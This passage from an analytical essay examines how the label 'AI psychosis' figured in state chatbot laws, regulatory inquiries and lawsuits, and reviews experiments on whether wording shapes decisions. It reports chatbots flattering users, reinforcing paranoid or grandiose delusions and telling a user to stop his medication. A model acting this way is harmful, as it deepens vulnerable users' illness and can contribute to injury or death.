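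The act also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", while New York requires companion chatbots to look for suicidal thoughts. The two rules are compatible because a therapist can judge a client's state in person, whereas a user may mention suicide to a companion chatbot when nobody else is there. Neither rule deals well with an ordinary chatbot that offers no therapy but keeps agreeing that the user has a divine mission.

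California followed in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot more broadly than New York does, as one that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs. A company may not run one unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps against sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

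None of these three laws mentions psychosis or delusions. Companies could comply with the New York and California laws by getting better at recognising suicidal users, even if their chatbots kept reinforcing delusions.

### What the states added in 2026

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 but names only eleven. The laws all require reminders that the chatbot is not human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* links the push for such laws to lawsuits over minors who harmed or killed themselves after using chatbots.

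Some states covered more than suicide. Georgia and Washington included self-harm related to eating disorders, although that problem has no well-known AI label. Connecticut's protocol also covers "imminent violence", according to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). This might help in a case like the murder-suicide in the attorneys general's letter, but only if the user mentions violence. A man convinced that his mother is spying on him may talk about the spying for months before he mentions violence.

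Rhode Island passed two laws in June, one about suicidal ideation and the other about AI in mental health treatment, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). The same month, New York lawmakers sent their governor a bill that would impose some of the country's strictest limits on chatbots that talk to children about mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

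One provision of the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* bears more directly on delusions. It requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Romantic attachment is common in reported cases of AI-associated psychosis, but the provision protects only minors, and many of the people in those cases were adults. The governor signed the law on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*.

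Delusions are among the reasons given for a California bill, the PAUSE Act, but they would not by themselves trigger its rule. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, clinicians have seen companion chatbots apparently worsen people's mental health, "leading to cases of delusions, self-harm, suicide, and harm to others". The bill would apply only when a user makes a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or someone else. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, the chatbot would then have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. It could keep replying to a user who believed it was God but expressed no intent to harm anyone.

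### A label in the headlines

Journalists and lawyers often used "AI psychosis" to explain these measures. *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (Brestovansky, February 2026) reports on two Hawaii bills. It describes "AI psychosis" as delusional beliefs that a chatbot makes worse, but both of its examples, Adam Raine and 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, are teenagers who died by suicide. *PA lawmakers advance SAFECHAT Act to protect children from AI chatbot interactions* (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026) mentions "AI psychosis" alongside lawsuits over harm to users when explaining a bill to protect minors.

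The Senate version of Hawaii's bill originally required operators to stop a chatbot from simulating a romantic connection or claiming to be sentient if the user was probably a minor. Both are common themes of AI-related delusions. The state attorney general's office warned that restricting what a chatbot may say could violate the First Amendment. Whether the amendment protects AI output is unsettled, and a Florida judge had rejected a similar argument from Character.AI's developer in the lawsuit over Setzer's death.

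The Hawaii Legislature removed the rule from the final act, *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which became law on 14 July. The press had called this an "AI psychosis" bill, and the rule was the part that had most to do with delusions. The free speech warning may be why it was removed, but the legislature did not explain the change in its stated findings. The act has a suicide protocol, requires reasonable measures against output that encourages users to seriously injure others, and bars companions from discouraging minors who want to leave a conversation. It applies only to "AI companions", defined nearly as in New York, whereas the February bill covered services such as ChatGPT.

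The label "AI psychosis" also reached officials through lawyers. Washington State's technology agency, in slides from October 2025 (WaTech (2025)), explained the term using a Psychology Today article and credited a blog post by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The firm's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* says California's new laws "seek to prevent 'AI psychosis'", although the companion chatbot law never mentions it. Someone who relied on that summary might expect much more protection against delusions than the law provides.

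| Measure | Where "AI psychosis" appears | Wording of the measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | A footnote, in the title of an article | "Sycophantic and delusional outputs" | Nothing new by law; it asks for 16 changes |
| Illinois, 2025 | Not in the act | "Therapy or psychotherapy services" | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy |
| New York, 2025 | Not in the law | "Suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm" | Detect these, refer the user to help, and give reminders that the chatbot is not human |
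| California, 2025 | A law firm's summary | "Suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" | Have a protocol to prevent such content and refer users to help |
| Washington, 2026 | A state agency's slides from the previous autumn | "Manipulative engagement techniques" | Take reasonable measures against these for minors, as well as having a suicide protocol |
| Hawaii, 2026 | A headline about the bill | "Suicidal ideation or self-harm" | Have a protocol for responding, and do not present the companion as professional care |

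### Regulators and their older categories

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor their products, mainly for harm to children and teenagers.

Members of the public had already been writing to the FTC about other harms. WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, a few of which described severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises, and used "AI psychosis" in its headline about them. In March 2025, before the label caught on, a mother in Utah was able to explain the problem without a name for it. She reported that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

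In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. To prove that a practice is unfair, it has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A delusion could make an injury harder to avoid, because the person may not realise that anything is wrong. The FTC would not need to prove that the delusion was part of a new illness.

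Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a product as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A program sold as a treatment for depression can be a medical device, but a general chatbot that people use for comfort usually is not. An FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Olisaeloka and colleagues want safety checks throughout a chatbot's life, including reports of adverse events. The FDA already has such a system for devices, but it would not cover most of the chatbots in the reported cases.

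The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by defining serious incidents by the harm that results. They include incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. The definition does not mention psychological harm separately, but the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies that health includes mental health. An episode of psychosis that put someone in hospital would presumably be serious enough. It would be harder to determine whether the AI had led to it, even indirectly, which researchers have not been able to do.

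China's internet regulator focused more on the user's state of mind. Its draft rules of December 2025 on human-like interactive AI would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if either became extreme. A person would have had to take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. These rules would have caught some people who were becoming psychotic, particularly those who were distressed or using the service all night. They could have missed someone who calmly explained a delusion for half an hour a day. They would also have required companies to monitor every user's emotions, which is a considerable intrusion for the sake of a rare harm.

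### Suing over a delusion

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project announced seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three were brought by people who had survived a mental health crisis. In the announcement, which Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) cites, the two groups accused ChatGPT of "supercharging AI delusions", a phrase that refers to a symptom rather than the popular diagnosis of "AI psychosis".

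Olisaeloka and colleagues describe one survivor, an Ontario man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who became convinced during three weeks of using ChatGPT that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. CTV News reported that he accused ChatGPT of driving him to psychosis.

The plaintiffs rely on ordinary legal theories. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users, was negligent and broke consumer protection law. None of these claims requires a diagnosis of "AI psychosis". The plaintiffs have to show that the product or the company was at fault, and that this was a substantial cause of their injuries. Using the label in court might hurt them, because OpenAI's lawyers could point out that it is not in any diagnostic manual.

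Torous reserves the truest form of "AI psychosis" for symptoms that a chatbot sets off in a healthy person. In an injury case, however, a defendant who makes an existing illness worse is generally responsible for the worsening, even if a healthier person would have been fine. So a patient with a history of psychosis could have a good claim without being a good example of "AI psychosis" in his sense. The history would still matter, because OpenAI could argue that the patient would have relapsed anyway.

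In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, the 83-year-old woman whose son killed her in the Connecticut murder-suicide, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. In *Raine*, OpenAI blamed the user for breaking its rules. That argument is weaker here because Adams was not the user. OpenAI could still argue that her son's illness or his own decision was the real cause of her death.

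No court appears to have decided at trial whether a chatbot company is liable for a user's delusions. The coordinated cases in San Francisco may eventually lead to a decision. If the defendants settle first, as Character.AI and Google agreed to do with several families in January 2026, the public may learn how much they paid but not whether the law required them to pay.

### "Digital forgery" and "Super Intelligence"

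The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Most people call the fakes "deepfakes", and the act's full title uses that word, but its rules use the more precise term "digital forgery". This means an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one.

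This act's term, "digital forgery," is narrower than the popular term "deepfake." It doesn't cover a fake recording of a politician's voice or a crude fake that would fool nobody. The narrower definition gives platforms and juries a test they can apply by looking at the image.

Lawmakers could write a similar rule about delusions if they defined the prohibited replies instead of the user's illness. For example, they could require companies to prevent their chatbots from confirming that a user has a divine mission or should stop taking prescribed medication. Psychosis-bench already scores replies in roughly this way. The rule would need exceptions for fiction, religion and users whose beliefs are true, such as someone whose neighbours really are spying on them. It would also face the free speech objection raised in Hawaii. "Delusional output", as the attorneys general define it, is much too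 broad for such a rule.

A government can also change a name without changing the rules. On 29 September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order did not change the legal definition of AI, so the new name did not by itself bring any company under a rule or release it from one. The name may still confuse people, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than humans, not for ordinary AI such as a spam filter.

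### What the name contributed

The best evidence that the term "AI psychosis" influenced officials is the change between the two letters from the attorneys general. In August 2025 they wrote about children. By December they were also writing about adults with delusions, and their footnotes cited press coverage of psychosis and "delusional spirals". Au Yeung and colleagues attribute the officials' demands for safeguards to public discussion of AI psychosis, and the timing fits. But as with OpenAI's changes, the deaths reported in the news might have prompted the demands even without the label.

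The label had much less influence on the rules. "Sycophancy", a technical term that OpenAI had already accepted for its own product, shaped the letter's demands more than any other word. The officials used it to decide what to ask companies to test, log and correct. "Delusional" came from the discussion of users' illnesses, but the officials had to redefine it to apply it to software, and the new definition was vague.

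Suicide was easier to legislate about than delusion, and this probably explains the statutes better than any label does. Lawmakers had heard from bereaved parents. They could require chatbots to refer users to the existing 988 crisis line, and California already had an Office of Suicide Prevention to receive companies' reports. Government Technology's coverage of Washington's bills quoted OpenAI's estimates for both suicidal planning and signs of psychosis or mania, but there was an obvious instruction to give the chatbot only for the first, since someone with delusions about a chatbot is unlikely to call a helpline about them.

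The choice will also affect what the public can find out. From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how many times their companion chatbots referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish data from the reports. Hawaii will start collecting similar figures in 2028. Neither law requires a company to count how often its chatbot agreed with a delusion.

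## Does the wording itself change what people decide?

"AI psychosis" caught on in the same months as reports of deaths, the first lawsuits and the recall of a flattering model, so it is almost impossible to tell from the history what effect the name had. Researchers can isolate a name's effect in an experiment by giving everyone the same story, randomly varying only the name, and comparing the answers. Most such experiments are about crime or drug addiction, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

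### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others proposed reforms such as better schools.

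A second experiment, with 253 American adults, changed a single word and found nearly the same gap, 71% to 54%. In a third, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a version with no metaphor. Which word they were given made no difference, so the word seems to matter only when it describes the problem.

Hardly any of the students thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most said the statistics had. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up from 2013, found the effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. An official who sincerely denies that a name made any difference could therefore be wrong.

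Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no detectable effect of the metaphor in four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a plain version, "Crime is a problem", and asked people to rank five policies. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about rising crime made people keener on enforcement, whichever version they read.

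The first three experiments had only about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, and in it 53% of those who read the beast wording ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read the virus wording, a slight difference opposite to the expected effect. Allowing for chance, those figures are just compatible with the beast wording truly raising support for enforcement by five percentage points, but not by 18.

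Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They combined some of the data from the fourth experiment with responses from 526 new participants and re-examined one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had classed this policy as enforcement, but a new group that Thibodeau and Boroditsky surveyed in 2014 rated it closer to reform. Reclassifying that policy as reform reversed the result.

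| How neighbourhood watch is counted | Beast readers choosing enforcement | Virus readers choosing enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| As reform | 34% | 30% |

The table shows the same 876 answers twice. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a decent reason for the change, but it is uncomfortable that the direction of the effect depends on it. The gap between 34% and 30% is also small enough to be chance in a simple comparison of the two percentages, though it became statistically significant in a model that accounted for traits such as age, sex and politics.

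Their other new experiment is more convincing, because it offered only two policies, street patrols and education reform. Among beast readers, 61.0% preferred patrols, compared with 53.4% of virus readers. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, also reported a successful replication, with 115 participants. But their result was significant only on a test for an effect in the expected direction, and only after they excluded answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. It was not significant when they followed the original method exactly.

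The effect is probably real, but much smaller than it first appeared. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a metaphor could make more difference than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. In 2015 they put the metaphor's effect at five to seven points and the gap between Republicans and other voters at 10 to 20.

Even five points may be more than a typical word moves opinion. Across 55 experiments with about 20,000 participants, metaphorical wording moved political opinions by an average of 0.04 standard deviations compared with plain wording. On an evenly split question, that is between one and two percentage points. ("Beast" and "virus" move opinion in opposite directions, so the gap between them should be larger than the gap between either one and a plain word.) The average effect was 0.27 for beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem, and 0.03 for attitudes, such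 as policy preferences. If the AI labels work in the same way, they may affect whom people blame more than which law they want.

In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked 178 people which aspect of Addison they would investigate before recommending anything. Police or prisons were chosen by 40% of those who read that crime was a beast and 22% of those who read that it was a virus. When the metaphor came at the end of the paragraph instead of the beginning, there was no clear difference. This suggests that a name matters most before people know much about a problem, as with a new harm, when it can influence what they look into. I would not put much weight on this result, because it comes from a single pair of small experiments by the team with the largest estimates.

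### Names for addiction

Wording can affect even clinicians who know a subject well. For *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?* (2010), Kelly and Westerhoff recruited 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences. Each read about a man described either as "a substance abuser" or as having "a substance use disorder". Those who read "substance abuser" agreed more strongly with a set of statements that he was to blame and deserved punishment, one of which proposed a jail sentence as a wake-up call.

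The name made no detectable difference on the other two scales, which covered how threatening the man seemed and whether he needed treatment. "Abuser" made clinicians more punitive, but there was no sign that it made them less willing to treat him.

A companion study found mostly large differences. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *The real stigma of substance use disorders*, 314 people compared an "abuser" with someone who had a "disorder" and said, for example, which of the two was more likely to be violent. The institute, which Kelly directs, concludes that clinicians are less susceptible to the wording than other people. But the studies used different methods. Anyone who sees two labels side by side, with no other information, has to assume that the difference means something. Doctors and jurors usually hear about one person under one name, so the clinician study is the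 better guide.

In *A US national randomized study to guide how best to reduce stigma*, Kelly, Greene and Abry tested six names for opioid addiction on 3,635 American adults in 2020. Everyone read about Alex, who was in treatment for opioid use. Depending on the version, the staff called Alex's condition a "problem", a "disorder", an "illness", a "disease", a "brain disease" or a "chronically relapsing brain disease". "Chronically relapsing brain disease" led people to blame Alex least, but compared with "problem", it also made them less hopeful about recovery and more inclined to see Alex as dangerous.

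These differences were small. On scales from 1 to 6, the longest name lowered optimism by 0.18 points and raised perceived danger by 0.13, the same increase in danger as changing Alex from a woman to a man. A medical word did not reliably reduce blame either, since people blamed Alex about as much for a "disease" as for a "problem".

Some of this is sensible inference rather than bias. "Chronically relapsing" means that the condition tends to come back, so readers have reason to be less hopeful. "AI psychosis" also implies facts about a case, namely that someone is severely ill and that AI is involved. A fair test of the name has to give every group those two facts and vary only the name.

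The addiction results also make it risky to predict a name's effect from only one of its associations. "AI psychosis" might lead people to blame the patient less and the chatbot more, but also to fear the patient more. Campaigners who use the name to shift blame to the chatbot could therefore increase fear of patients too.

### Japan renames schizophrenia

In 2002 the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology replaced Japan's term for schizophrenia, *seishin bunretsu byo* (roughly "mind-split disease"), with *togo shitcho sho*, usually translated as "integration disorder". A national federation of patients' families had asked for a new name in 1993, partly because many doctors avoided saying the old one to patients.

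The psychiatrist Mitsumoto Sato reports in *Renaming schizophrenia* (2006) that doctors told patients their diagnosis in 36.7% of cases in 2002 and 69.7% in 2004. This rise of 33 percentage points is far larger than any effect in the crime experiments, and it reflects what doctors did rather than what they thought of an invented patient.

But the society introduced the new name together with a new explanation of the illness, as a treatable condition that develops when stress acts on an existing vulnerability. Japanese doctors were also becoming more open with patients in general, including about cancer. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much disclosure would have risen anyway. It would help to know whether doctors also became more open about a serious diagnosis that kept its name over those years, such as bipolar disorder.

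I still think the new name caused a good part of the rise. Two years is a short time for such a large change in habits, and a doctor who finds a name too cruel to say has less reason to stay silent once it has been replaced. In one prefecture, 86% of psychiatrists found the new term more suitable for telling patients their diagnosis.

The evidence on stigma is weaker. Takahashi and colleagues (2009) found, in a timed word-sorting test, that Japanese students associated the old name with "criminal" more strongly than they did the new one. But Koike and colleagues (2016) analysed Japanese newspapers and television news from 1985 to 2013 and found that headlines about schizophrenia were roughly as negative after the change as before. A new name starts with few associations, but it can pick up the old ones if journalists keep using it in stories about violence.

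Renaming worked quickly in Japan partly because a professional body could get doctors to use the new term. NIST had no such power when it recommended "confabulation", and most people kept using "hallucination". The old Japanese name also made doctors' work harder, because they had to say it directly to patients. None of the three AI labels interferes with anyone's work in that way. A doctor can ask about chatbots without mentioning "AI psychosis", and an engineer can fix a false answer without calling it a hallucination.

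### Names for AI systems

A few experiments have varied how AI itself is described. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500, and the press often wrote as if the machine were the artist. Epstein and colleagues (*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, 2020) described an AI art project to some people as the work of an agent and to others as made with a tool. The agent wording made the AI seem more human and changed how people divided responsibility among those involved. This is the closest existing test of the complaint that "hallucinate" shifts blame from a company to its machine. But the experiment varied a whole description rather than one verb, and people may assign credit for a painting differently from blame for an injury.

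In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer and colleagues pointed out that experiments on automated decisions had used "a computer program", "an algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably to describe similar systems to participants. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they found that the term affected how complex a system seemed and how people evaluated it, including how far they trusted it. Two researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether people trust machines because they had used different words for the machine.

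Human-sounding language does not always increase people's trust in a product, as its critics fear it will. Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to "Probabilistic Automation"*, showed 954 people descriptions of invented products, some written as if the product could think or communicate and some in plainer terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions.

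### An experiment on the three labels

Direct tests of whether the words "hallucination", "confabulation", "jailbreak" and "AI psychosis" change what people decide are hard to find. The arguments that "hallucination" excuses companies, or that "AI psychosis" stigmatises patients, depend mostly on what the words seem to imply, though they would not be difficult to test.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a customer that the state is suing a solar company, and the customer cancels a contract. Everyone in an experiment reads the same account, which explains that the chatbot generated a false statement. One group then reads that this was a "hallucination", while other groups read "confabulation", "fabrication" or "error". The main question they answer is whether the developer should pay for the loss.

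A study of "jailbreak" could show all participants the same conversation, in which a user gets a forbidden answer, but label it "jailbreak" for some and "safeguard failure" for others. Participants would then divide the blame between the user and the company. A study of "AI psychosis" could give all participants the same case history of a psychotic man who used a chatbot heavily, but call his condition "AI psychosis", "AI-associated psychosis" or simply "psychosis". The questions should cover fear of the patient as well as blame, because the addiction research found that a change of wording can reduce one and increase the other.

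The experiment would have to be large. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of two groups who would make the developer pay. The 7.84 comes from the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To tell 50% from 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or more than 6,000 for the four names. An 18-point gap like the one between 74% and 56% would take only about 106 per group. Studies designed with the larger gap in mind will keep getting contradictory results if the true effect is five points. The researchers should also decide how to classify every answer before they collect any, to avoid another argument like the one over neighbourhood watch.

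A second experiment could test whether a name helps people notice a harm, which may matter more than whether it changes their opinion of a harm they have already noticed. Researchers could give doctors a short article about patients who became deluded while using chatbots. Half the copies would use the term "AI psychosis" and the other half would only describe the problem. Some weeks later, the doctors would interview actors playing new patients, and the researchers would record how many doctors asked about chatbots. A third group of doctors would read nothing, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the article from the effect of the name.

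### From survey participants to regulators and engineers

Among people reading about a problem for the first time, my guess is that swapping one reasonable name for another changes the share who choose a given policy by between zero and eight percentage points, most likely towards the lower end. That could decide a close vote but would rarely overturn a clear majority. The effect on blame may be somewhat larger.

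I expect wording to have less effect on regulators and courts, mainly because they hear from both sides. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing, which includes changes in emphasis and argument as well as wording. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but only small ones in more realistic studies where people met competing frames. Its effects on behaviour were negligible. In *Raine*, OpenAI wrote of "misuse" while the family's lawyer blamed the product, so a judge will hear more than one description.

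The clinicians' answers about jail suggest that expertise reduces the effect of wording but doesn't eliminate it. They were responding to a short description of a stranger, though, and an official who spends months on an investigation has much more information. Engineers probably depend even less on the name once they have a test, because the test determines what they fix.

A name can have a much larger effect when somebody writes it into a rule, because people then have to act on its definition. The attorneys general asked companies to test for "delusional outputs", and a company that agreed would have to work out what that covers, even if the word barely influenced how its staff thought.

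The survey experiments also measure only how people respond to a story that researchers have already chosen and given them. They can't show whether a memorable name makes an editor run a story, a relative search for help or a scientist apply for a grant. Those effects could be larger than a few points, but measuring them would require following real cases over time.
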